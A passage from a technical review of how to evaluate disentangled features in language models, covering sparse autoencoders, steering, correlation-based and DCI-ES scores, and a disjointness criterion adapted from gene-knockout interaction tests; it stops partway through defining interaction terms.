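# Disjointness and Independence as Criteria for Disentangled Representations

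## Features, concepts and steering in language models

A representation is disentangled when it separates concepts, so that someone can read or change one without disturbing the others. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, want such a representation of the numbers inside a language model. They split those numbers into features, each of which should stand for one concept, such as a subject or a tone. They can then test a feature by steering, which means setting its strength while the model runs and seeing how the generated text changes.

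Steering a feature sometimes changes more than intended. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, continue the words "Once upon a time". Without steering, the model wrote about a parent buying a box of pencils. With a "science" feature turned up, it wrote about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder. They then instead turned up a science feature from a different training set, in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together. The model wrote about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition, so steering had added positive sentiment along with science.

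A single adjective is weak evidence, and a perfect correlation is the hardest case because the training data contain no example of one concept without the other. But the problem also occurs in easier cases. In the revised version of the paper, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that steering one feature often affects many concepts "even in idealized settings". The two versions differ in their method of choosing features and in some definitions and numbers, so it matters which version a figure comes from.

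### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation. In Pythia-70M, a very small model used repeatedly in this research, the list has 512 entries (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). After the last layer, the model uses the activation to score every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

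A single number inside the network seldom has only one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A direction is a fixed combination of all of an activation's entries, and each activation contains more or less of it. A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

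Overlap can also come from the data. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that a common way of finding concept directions in image models produces similar directions for "beard" and "necktie", because the two often appear together in pictures of men in a widely used dataset of celebrity photographs.

In this line of research, a concept is a labelled property of a text, with several possible values. Mueller and colleagues use four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Their sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" has the values active, present, positive and science.

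To find out whether an activation $h$ carries a concept value, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds the results up:

$$\ell = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}.$$

The sum $\ell$ is the probe's logit, and $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text has the value. Solving for $\ell$ gives $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds, so the logit of such a probe is also called the log-odds. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 means 0.88 and a logit of 4 means 0.98. The steps from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4 each multiply the odds by about 7.4, but the second step changes the probability much less. This makes the logit a better measure for steering, where probabilities quickly get close to 0 or 1. The log-odds effect of steering is the change it causes in a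 probe's logit.

For a concept with several values, the probe computes one logit per value and converts them jointly into probabilities. A single logit is then not exactly a log-odds, because the value's probability also depends on the other logits. Mueller and colleagues still report the change in the logit as log-odds.

The researchers steer at a middle layer of the model but measure the effect with probes at the final layer, which is closer to what the model will write. To check whether the probes were mixing concepts up, they tested each probe on every concept and found high accuracy on its own concept and chance accuracy on the others. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because they ran the test on ordinary activations, and strong steering can push an activation far from anything in a probe's training data.

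### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations while the language model itself stays fixed. Its encoder turns an activation into a longer list of feature values, most of which should be zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. (Anything that maps activations to features in this way is a featurizer, and a probe can serve as one too.) In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, with $h$ for the activation and $f$ for the list of feature values,

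$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat h = W_d f + b_d = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1 ,$$

where training minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over all the activations.

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix $W_e$ belongs to one feature and measures how strongly a pattern is present in the activation. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so each feature is either zero or positive. The second line is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction $d_i$ for feature $i$, and the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ is a constant offset plus the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature value. In the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, the encoder turned 512 numbers into 4,096 features.

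The loss $\mathcal{L}$ has two terms. The first grows with the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of all feature values, so every active feature adds to the loss. The directions $d_i$ must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to match.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the sparsity penalty pulls all positive feature values towards zero, including those that should be large. It also doesn't guarantee much sparsity. In the first version of the paper by Mueller and colleagues, the ReLU autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had about half of their features active at a time.

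Two properties of this design matter for steering. First, each feature has one set of weights that detects it and another that writes it, and the two can point in different directions. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another small model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Second, training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and the loss doesn't take into account concepts or what later layers do with an activation. Researchers hope that the features also match concepts, and that steering each one changes only its own concept, but they have to check this separately.

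Sparse autoencoders have several variants. Gao and colleagues' Top-K autoencoder drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature values, setting the rest to zero. SpADE, introduced in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), gives each feature a prototype point and computes the feature values from the activation's squared distances to these points, so only features with nearby prototypes stay active. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) takes the difference between two texts' activations as input, and its few active features should then correspond to the concepts in which the texts differ.

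Hindupur and colleagues argue that every autoencoder design builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. Top-K separates concepts by angle, and because $k$ is fixed, it suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. Some concepts in real models fit neither assumption well. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. SpADE is meant to handle both concepts that a flat boundary can't separate and concepts that differ in dimension. So when an autoencoder fails to separate two concepts, the language model itself may still separate them.

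### How steering works

Suppose that feature $i$ is the one for science, and that $m_i$ is the highest value it reached on the training data. Mueller and colleagues steer with it as follows:

1. Encode the activation $h$ at the chosen layer, which gives the feature values $f$.
2. Set $f_i$ to $\alpha m_i$, where the coefficient $\alpha$ controls the strength, and leave all the other feature values alone.
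3. Decode the altered list.
4. Add the reconstruction error $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild from the original activation, and let the model carry on from the result.

Since only one feature value has changed and the decoder is linear apart from its offset, the four steps boil down to

$$\tilde h = h + (\alpha m_i - f_i)\, d_i .$$

Steering changes the activation at that layer only by moving it along one direction, $d_i$. If the feature's maximum was 4, its present value is 1 and $\alpha$ is 5, the activation moves $5 \times 4 - 1 = 19$ units. The first version of the paper uses 5 as its standard coefficient, which sets the feature to five times the highest value it reached in training.

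The formula is so simple because the last step adds the error back. Without that step, the model would continue from a reconstructed activation with pieces missing, and nobody could tell which changes came from the science feature and which from the missing pieces. These pieces can be large. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In the first version of the paper by Mueller and colleagues, the Top-K autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B missed about 22 percent of the variance in the activations even when the training data had no built-in correlations, while the ReLU autoencoders missed little more than 1 percent. If the researchers had not added the error back, a comparison of the two types would have partly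 measured how badly each one damages the model.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses a different procedure. It adds an amount to the feature's current value instead of replacing it, and passes on the decoded activation without the reconstruction error. Because the error is left out, even adding zero changes what the model computes, so effects from the two procedures are not strictly comparable.

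In the same paper, Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. One feature in their study responds strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately does nothing useful, and turning it up a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature's effect has no such link to the words that activate it, but at a suitable strength it produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess, and at too high a strength it produces "hair hair hair". In a sample of 6,800 features from two Gemma-2 models, few scored high as both input and output features. So the feature that best detects science in a text may be a poor choice for making a text scientific.

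### Three questions about a feature

*Does a feature track one concept?* A researcher can answer this by observation alone. In *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, an interpretable feature is one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and correlation-based scores measure how close a set of features comes to that ideal. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists two ways of interpreting a feature: finding the inputs that activate it most, and intervening along its decoder direction. Answering the other two questions requires intervention.

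To test whether two features interact, a researcher steers with each feature alone and then with both together. If the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, the features do not interact and are disjoint.

Under the criterion of independence, steering a feature should change only one concept. To test this, the researcher steers for one concept and checks whether any others change.

Controlling a model by steering requires knowing whether changing one concept also changes others. Suppose a hospital steers a model towards scientific language for its summaries of drug trials. If the science feature also raises positive sentiment, the summary of a failed trial will sound more positive than the results justify. The hospital would have little reason to check for this, because the language is as scientific as it asked for. Most evaluations of steering would also miss the problem because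 they look at one concept at a time. A test that checks only whether the story about the girl became more scientific would count the "brave little girl" as a success. Mueller and colleagues therefore regard independence as a limit on how far people can trust a steering method to behave the same way in a new context.

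## What correlation-based scores measure and report

To check by observation whether a feature tracks one concept, researchers need texts whose concepts are already known. Mueller and colleagues generated such texts with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building a sentence step by step by choosing at random among permitted phrases. Because the rules carry concept labels, every sentence comes with a correct value for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, a positive news sentence can have "the successful team" or "the innovative company" as its subject, and a negative sentence can include "without proper justification". The revised version uses 382,459 sentences for training and the first version uses 382,884. Both use 1,007 for testing.

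The two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stay frozen, and only the featurizers' training data change. The researchers pick two concept values, usually science and positive sentiment, and select training sentences so that the correlation between them is anywhere from 0 to 1. If each value occurred in a quarter of the sentences, a correlation of 0.5 would make 62.5 percent of the science sentences positive, and a correlation of 0.9 would make 92.5 percent positive. The test sentences have no built-in correlations, so a feature that has learned "science and positive" as a single pattern will do worse on them than a feature that has learned science alone.

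The researchers trained ReLU, Top-K, SpADE and sparse shift autoencoders on these data. For comparison they added autoencoders that other groups had trained on large natural-text corpora, the model's individual neurons, an untrained autoencoder with random weights, and supervised probes. Most of these featurizers use activations from the middle layer, but the sparse shift autoencoder uses the last layer because its theory applies there. The researchers acknowledge that this complicates the comparison between architectures.

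### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how strongly the best single feature for each concept correlates with that concept's labels. It uses yes-or-no labels, so a concept with several values is split into several labels. Domain, for example, becomes four labels, such as news or not and science or not. The four concepts have eleven values in all.

For each value $v$, Mueller and colleagues first find the feature whose values have the strongest correlation $\rho$ with the label, positive or negative, on the training data $\mathcal{D}$. They then measure that feature's correlation again on the test data $\mathcal{T}$:

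$$i^*(v) = \arg\max_i \big|\rho_{\mathcal{D}}(f_i, v)\big|$$

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|V_j|}\sum_{v\in V_j}\rho_{\mathcal{T}}\big(f_{i^*(v)}, v\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of concepts and $V_j$ is the set of values of concept $j$. Averaging within each concept before averaging across concepts gives tense, which has two values, the same weight as domain, which has four. An MCC of 1 requires every chosen feature to have one fixed value when its label applies and another when it doesn't. A feature that responds strongly to some science sentences and weakly to others has a correlation below 1 with the science label, even if it responds only to science sentences.

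MCC is popular. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 conference papers on causal representation learning and a related field and found that 25 of them relied on it. Three of the researchers behind this review also worked on the study by Mueller and colleagues. They argue that MCC can be high for features that mix concepts, and their algebra shows by how much. Take two concepts $z_1$ and $z_2$ with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, and a feature whose value is $z_1 + a z_2$. The feature's correlation with $z_1$ is

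$$\frac{1 + a\rho}{\sqrt{1 + a^2 + 2a\rho}} .$$

If $a$ is 0.5, the feature responds half as strongly to the second concept as to the first. Its correlation with $z_1$ is 0.89 even when the concepts are uncorrelated, and rises to 0.99 when their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. As $\rho$ approaches 1, so does the feature's score, although the feature is just as mixed.

Mueller and colleagues avoid the most serious form of this problem by scoring features on uncorrelated test sentences. But a score of 0.89 is misleadingly high for a feature with such a large admixture of another concept, and using an uncorrelated test set doesn't correct that.

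Joshi and colleagues also computed the MCC of pure noise. With half as many features as samples, it was 0.83 instead of 0. This happens because MCC searches for the best match, and among many meaningless features some will correlate with a concept by chance. For $L$ features and $N$ samples, they derive an approximate lower limit of $\sqrt{2\ln L / N}$, and they advise against trusting MCC when $L/N$ is above 0.1. Their formula suggests that this ratio is only a rough guide. Ten features and 20 samples give a limit of 0.48, while 4,096 features and 8,192 samples, the same ratio, give less than 0.05. The problem is therefore mainly with small samples. Mueller and colleagues largely avoid it by choosing features on one set of sentences and scoring them on another. A meaningless feature that correlated with a concept by chance in the training sentences has an expected correlation of zero in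 the test sentences.

The abbreviation MCC can also cause confusion, because *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with known feature directions, uses it for a different quantity. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the benchmark's MCC pairs each decoder direction with a true direction and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. This measures the direction a feature writes in, whereas the MCC of Mueller and colleagues measures when a feature is active. The two can disagree. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained autoencoders on a toy model with 22 well-represented features. Two of the 22 in a good autoencoder, and 17 in a poor one, closely matched the decoder direction of an autoencoder feature that stayed inactive when they were present.

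### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

MCC condenses everything into one number, so a low score doesn't reveal what went wrong. A feature may mix several concepts, or a concept may be spread over several features. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe a set of scores that separates these cases. (The S stands for size, the ratio of concepts to features, which Mueller and colleagues leave out.)

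The scores start from a probe trained to predict all $K$ concepts from all $L$ features. The trained probe provides a table of importances $R_{ij}$, which measure how much feature $i$ contributes to predicting concept $j$. The importances are nonnegative and sum to 1 for each concept.

Disentanglement ($D$) measures whether a feature matters for only one concept. It rescales the feature's importances so that they add up to 1 across concepts, and then computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

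$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

Suppose there are four concepts and a feature has rescaled importances of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. With logarithms to base 4, the entropy is about 0.12, so the feature's disentanglement is about 0.88. If all four importances are 0.25, the entropy is 1 and the disentanglement is 0. The score falls quickly as importance spreads across concepts. A feature with importances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gets only 0.32, although the probe uses it mostly for one concept. The overall $D$ averages the feature scores, weighting each by the feature's total importance, so features that the probe hardly uses barely affect it.

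Completeness ($C$) turns the question around and measures whether a concept needs only one feature:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}$$

Completeness is 1 if only one feature contributes to predicting concept $j$, and 0 if all $L$ features contribute equally. Because the base of the logarithm is the number of features, a large autoencoder can spread a concept over several features without lowering the score much. With 4,096 features, ten equal contributors give a completeness of 0.72, and a hundred give 0.45.

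Informativeness ($I$) measures how well the probe predicts the concepts. Eastwood and colleagues define it as one minus the expected prediction loss, and Mueller and colleagues use the probe's accuracy.

Explicitness ($E$) measures how simple a probe can be and still predict well. To compute it, one trains a series of probes of increasing capacity, from $\kappa_1$ to $\kappa_T$. Capacity could be the depth of a decision tree, for example. One then plots each probe's loss on held-out data and takes the area $A_j$ between this curve and the lowest loss that any of the probes reached:

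$$E_j = 1 - \frac{A_j}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(b_j - b_j^*)}$$

Here $b_j$ is the loss of a baseline that ignores the features, and $b_j^*$ is the lowest possible loss. If the simplest probe does as well as any other, the area is zero and $E_j$ is 1. If the loss falls linearly from $b_j$ to $b_j^*$ as capacity grows, $E_j$ is 0.

### What perfect scores imply

A representation identifies concepts if it recovers them except for certain harmless changes, such as reordering the features. Allowing more changes makes the claim weaker. Eastwood and colleagues connect combinations of perfect scores to three forms of identifiability, after scaling all features and concepts to mean zero and variance one.

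| Perfect scores | How the features relate to the concepts |
|---|---|
| $I = E = 1$ | The features are an invertible linear mixture of the concepts. |
| $D = C = I = 1$ | Each feature is an invertible function of one concept, in any order. |
| $D = C = I = E = 1$ | Each feature equals one concept, apart from order and sign. |

The first row is a weak test of disentanglement. Suppose two features are $f_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $f_2 = z_1 - z_2$. A linear probe recovers $z_1$ perfectly as half their sum and $z_2$ as half their difference, so informativeness and explicitness are both 1. Yet each feature is equally important for both concepts, so disentanglement is 0. Mueller and colleagues point out that steering isn't guaranteed to work here, because the single feature chosen may be a mixture of concepts.

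These implications hold only if there are as many features as concepts, the simplest probe is linear, and a feature has zero importance only when the probe ignores it completely. A sparse autoencoder violates the first condition by design, since it has far more features than there are labelled concepts. For sparse autoencoders, the table can therefore help interpret the scores but cannot prove identifiability.

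### Results on the grammar data

In the revised version, probes have higher MCCs than the sparse autoencoders at training correlations of up to 0.9. This is expected, since the probes learn from the labels. A probe also has the advantage of combining all the entries of an activation, while the MCC of an autoencoder allows only one feature per concept value. In the first version, the researchers recommend supervised methods whenever one knows in advance which concepts to look for.

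Correlated training data make most methods perform worse, but only at higher correlations. In the first version, probes and SpADE autoencoders hold roughly steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then get worse, while sparse shift autoencoders hold steady until the correlation reaches 1. In principle, a few sentences in which one concept appears without the other are enough to separate the two, so the decline above 0.5 is due to the methods rather than the data.

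Experiments on artificial data point to a likely cause. When *SynthSAEBench* made the true features more strongly correlated, its autoencoders explained more of the variance in the activations but did slightly worse when probed for the true features. An autoencoder can use fewer latents by merging two features that usually occur together, and its reconstructions don't get worse as long as the correlation lasts. Reconstructions could get worse on the uncorrelated test sentences of Mueller and colleagues. In the first version of their paper, the variance that Top-K autoencoders explained in Gemma-2-2B fell from 78.1 to 73.1 percent as the training correlation rose from 0 to 1, although ReLU autoencoders showed no such loss.

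The autoencoders look better under DCI-ES than under MCC. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness are high for every architecture, and only completeness is low. This means that most features matter for only one concept and a simple probe can recover every concept, but each concept is spread over many features, which is known as feature splitting. Mueller and colleagues had expected this because it is a familiar problem with sparse autoencoders.

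The number of features a concept needs was measured with $k$-sparse probes, which may use only $k$ features. A probe was first trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and a new probe was then trained on only the $k$ features with the largest weights. Performance levelled off at around ten features for Top-K, SpADE and sparse shift autoencoders, and for autoencoders trained on natural text. For ReLU autoencoders, it was still rising at 10 to 50 features. Ten features is a lot for a concept as simple as the past tense if the aim is one feature per concept.

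Splitting may also explain part of the low MCCs. Joshi and colleagues constructed representations in which several features jointly determine each concept and no feature mixes concepts. Increasing the number of features per concept from two to ten lowered the MCC from about 0.85 to about 0.65, although the concepts remained fully recoverable. A modest MCC therefore does not prove that features mix concepts.

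A high disentanglement score, on the other hand, may overstate how well the concepts are separated. In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues made every feature a linear mixture of all the concepts. Disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept to about 0.80 with ten, even though the features were just as mixed. Sparse autoencoders have many more than ten features per concept, so this effect could account for some of the disentanglement that Mueller and colleagues report. It is hard to judge how much, because Joshi and colleagues used constructed representations and didn't study concepts with discrete values, such as tense.

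Good probing performance is also weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or the decoder keeps its random initial weights. When a probe could use five features, these partly random versions came within 3 to 8 percent of the trained ones.

Science and positive sentiment might be an unusual pair, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the MCC measurements with a correlation between past tense and passive voice. Probes again did best by far, but their scores dropped sharply at a correlation of 0.9. Top-K autoencoders were again among the best of those trained on the grammar's sentences. The main difference from the first pair was that autoencoders trained on natural text recovered the past tense far better than the others, especially in Gemma-2-2B. The ranking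 of methods therefore doesn't depend on a single pair, although two pairs from the same grammar are still limited evidence.

### From high scores to a prediction about steering

Mueller and colleagues' steering experiments contradicted a prediction they had drawn from these results. They had expected that, if most features matter for only one concept, turning up one of them would change only that concept. Low completeness suggested a different problem, that a single feature might not be enough to control its concept in every context.

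This could happen because MCC and DCI-ES are computed from feature values and labels alone. They don't use the decoder directions or the later layers of the language model. Suppose someone gave the science feature the decoder direction of the positive-sentiment feature and left the encoder unchanged. Every score would stay the same, but steering with the science feature would add positive sentiment to the activation. Training would not produce such an extreme case, because the mismatch would ruin the reconstructions. But a feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ considerably, as Nanda's median similarity of 0.5 indicates. The labels also describe the model's input sentence, whereas steering is meant to change its output.

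Comparing features with the model's own output instead of with input labels would close this last gap, but it still wouldn't be enough. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove this for a broad class of models. Let $F(h)$ be the output that the later layers compute from an activation $h$. The activations in a dataset vary in some directions and may not vary at all in others. Pick a direction $\zeta$ of the second kind, fix one observed activation $h_0$, and define an alternative model

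$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta\cdot(h - h_0) .$$

The added term is zero on every activation in the dataset, so both models give the same outputs, and every correlation and probe is identical. But if steering adds a vector $u$ to the activation, the effects in the two models differ by $u\cdot\zeta$. If $u$ has a component outside the observed directions, a suitable $\zeta$ can make this difference any real number. Correlations and probes computed on the dataset therefore can't determine the effect of steering with such a $u$.

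How much this matters depends on the dataset. Guo and colleagues evaluated groups of at most eleven prompts, which can vary in at most ten directions, so nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those directions. The hundreds of thousands of sentences in the grammar data probably vary at least slightly in many more directions, which weakens this argument. But the standard steering strength in the first version was five times a feature's highest training value, which still takes the activation well beyond anything observed. Correlations in the data don't determine what happens there either.

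Guo and colleagues found this problem in practice when they had Gemma-2-9B continue the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked features by a score based on observation. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", which was 0.349, but setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact as an illustration, but their broader results agree with it. They also set single features to zero across four combinations of model and autoencoder. When the output changed, probes correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17 to 35 percent of cases. Some of these errors occur because the probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens.

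Gradients measure how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in the activation, and predictions based on them were right in 91 to 97 percent of cases. But a gradient describes only the effect on the output it was computed for. A feature with a large, correctly predicted effect on science could have an equally large effect on sentiment, and finding that out requires measuring sentiment too.

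## Disjointness: when two interventions do not interact

Measuring every concept while steering one feature doesn't show what will happen when two features are steered together. Geneticists have long had the same problem with genes. Early researchers crossed fruit flies and found that those with mutations in both the *Bar* and *glass* genes died early in development, while those with only one of the mutations lived. The review *Synthetic lethal gene pairs* describes this as an early case of synthetic lethality, in which a cell or organism survives the loss of either gene but not the loss of both. Some cancer drugs exploit this effect. In tumours with BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations, one way of repairing DNA barely works, so the cells depend on another that uses PARP proteins. According to *DNA Repair Pathways as Determinants of PARP Inhibitor Resistance and Therapeutic Targets*, drugs that block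 PARP kill these cells and spare normal ones.

Experiments on single genes can't reveal synthetic lethality, because losing either gene alone looks harmless. To find an interaction, a researcher has to predict what two interventions would do together if they did not interact, and compare that prediction with the result. Xu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data*, worked out two such predictions for pairs of gene knockouts, which disable chosen genes. Mueller and colleagues adapted this work into their criterion for features.

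### Separable and disjoint knockouts

Xu and colleagues wanted to detect interactions in microscope images of cells without deciding in advance what to look for. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability density of images $x$ of untreated cells. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the densities after knocking out gene A or gene B, and $p_{ab}$ the density after knocking out both. The images depend on latent variables, which are unobserved properties of the cell, and each knockout changes some of them.

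Two knockouts are separable if no latent variable is directly affected by both. For separable knockouts, Xu and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{p_{ab}(x)}{p_0(x)} = \frac{p_a(x)}{p_0(x)}\cdot\frac{p_b(x)}{p_0(x)} .$$

The proof assumes that the latent variables and the image determine each other through a smooth map. The density of an image is then a product with one factor for each latent variable, times a term for the conversion from latent variables to pixels. Dividing by $p_0$ cancels the conversion term and every factor that the knockout leaves alone. The ratio for gene A therefore contains only the factors that A changes, and the ratio for gene B only those that B changes. Since they have no factor in common, the ratio for the double knockout is their product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the changes in log-density add:

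$$\log p_{ab} - \log p_0 = (\log p_a - \log p_0) + (\log p_b - \log p_0) .$$

Two knockouts are disjoint if the changes in the density itself add:

$$p_{ab} - p_0 = (p_a - p_0) + (p_b - p_0) .$$

This happens, for example, when a sample contains several cell types and each knockout changes the appearance of different types without changing how common they are.

Two gene knockouts can be separable without being disjoint. Suppose that 10 percent of untreated cells have an enlarged nucleus and, independently, 10 percent have a ragged membrane. Knocking out gene A raises the first figure to 50 percent, and knocking out gene B raises the second to 50 percent. The share of cells with both abnormalities is then 1 percent without treatment, 5 percent after either knockout and 25 percent after both. The knockouts are separable because each multiplies the share by five and together they multiply it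 by 25. They are not disjoint because the increases would have to add, giving $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$ percent after both.

Xu and colleagues call disjointness a strong form of non-interaction, but neither equation implies the other. If both hold, substituting one into the other gives

$$\big(p_a(x) - p_0(x)\big)\big(p_b(x) - p_0(x)\big) = 0 .$$

Both can therefore be true only if no kind of image becomes more or less common under each of the two knockouts.

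### What disjointness makes predictable

Disjointness is useful because it applies to every measurement at once. Let $h(x)$ be any quantity that someone can compute from an image, such as the area of the nucleus. Its average is the integral of $h$ times the density, so if the density changes add, the changes in the average add too:

$$\mathbb{E}_{ab}[h] = \mathbb{E}_a[h] + \mathbb{E}_b[h] - \mathbb{E}_0[h] .$$

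When two gene knockouts do not interact, the average result of the double knockout can be predicted without running it. Xu and colleagues estimate that testing every pair of the roughly 20,000 human genes would take about 200 million experiments, not counting repeats, so predicting even some of the results would save a lot of work. Simple predictions can also be hard to beat in this field. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) found that none of seven deep learning models predicted gene activity after one or two perturbations better than deliberately simple methods did.

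Additive effects on one measurement do not imply that two interventions are disjoint. In the example with the enlarged nuclei, the average number of abnormalities per cell is 0.2 without treatment, 0.6 after either knockout and 1.0 after both. The effects add exactly, although the knockouts are not disjoint. Additivity in a single measurement is therefore weak evidence for disjointness as Xu and colleagues define it.

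Their test compares whole distributions instead. It mixes images of double knockouts with an equal number of images of untreated cells, and mixes images of the two single knockouts in the same way. If the knockouts are disjoint, the two mixtures have the same distribution, because $p_{ab} + p_0 = p_a + p_b$. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy then searches a large family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the mixtures. For separability, the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Averaging the log-density equation over untreated cells gives

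$$D(p_0\Vert p_{ab}) = D(p_0\Vert p_a) + D(p_0\Vert p_b),$$

and the size of any difference between the two sides serves as the interaction score.

Xu and colleagues first checked both tests on artificial data, where the tests correctly identified the interacting pairs. They then knocked out all 1,225 pairs from a set of 50 genes in human blood-vessel cells and used a neural network to convert images of the cells into lists of 1,024 numbers. Both tests gave high scores to several pairs of genes involved in programmed cell death or in breaking down proteins, two processes in which synthetic lethality is common.

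In practice one can't know that a pair is disjoint without testing it, so the researchers also tried to predict which untested pairs would interact. Their algorithm chose 500 pairs, ten at a time, using the disjointness scores of the pairs it had already tested. It found all the pairs with scores in the top 5 percent, while the alternative methods found barely half. Its advantage was much smaller for interactions already listed in biological databases. The correlation between scores and known interactions was also fairly low, and Xu and colleagues could not tell whether high scores for pairs with no known interaction were false alarms or undiscovered interactions. The experiment therefore supports using the scores to find departures from additivity, but it is less clear what those departures mean biologically. The choice of genes also favoured known interactions, so the set doesn't represent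 the genome.

### From knockouts to steering

Mueller and colleagues replace the two knockouts with two steering operations and the image with a concept value. Let $p_0$ now be the probability that a probe assigns to a concept value, such as positive sentiment, without steering. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be its probabilities when someone steers with feature $i$ or feature $j$, and $p_{ij}$ its probability when they steer with both. In the first version of the paper, the features are disjoint if

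$$p_{ij} - p_0 = (p_i - p_0) + (p_j - p_0) .$$

In the revised version, the same equation appears with log-probabilities:

$$\log p_{ij} - \log p_0 = (\log p_i - \log p_0) + (\log p_j - \log p_0) .$$

Moving everything to one side gives

$$\log p_{ij} + \log p_0 - \log p_i - \log p_j = 0 ,$$

which is the form in which Xu and colleagues test separability. The revision thus kept the name "disjointness" but changed its equation to one with the algebraic form of separability.

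The equation of Mueller and colleagues shares only its form with the separability theorem. The theorem relates the density of a whole observation to latent variables, while the equation is about one probability from one probe. If the equation holds, that doesn't show that the two features act on different variables inside the model.

The original meaning of disjointness would also be far too strict for steering a single text. Without random sampling, each of the four conditions produces one activation at the final layer. The two mixtures then match only if the unsteered and doubly steered activations are the same pair as the two singly steered ones, so steering one of the two features alone must leave the unsteered activation unchanged. Mueller and colleagues require only that the effects on a concept add, which is a much weaker condition.

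The first version describes disjoint features as occupying "non-overlapping subspaces" of the model's representations, where a subspace is the set of activations formed by combining certain directions. The revision instead explains disjointness as the absence of interaction terms, although it still mentions non-overlapping or disjoint subspaces in places. The equation does not settle whether additive effects are evidence for separate subspaces.

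An interaction term is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. If $\Delta_i$, $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_{ij}$ are the changes in a probe's logit under the three kinds of steering, the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j .$$

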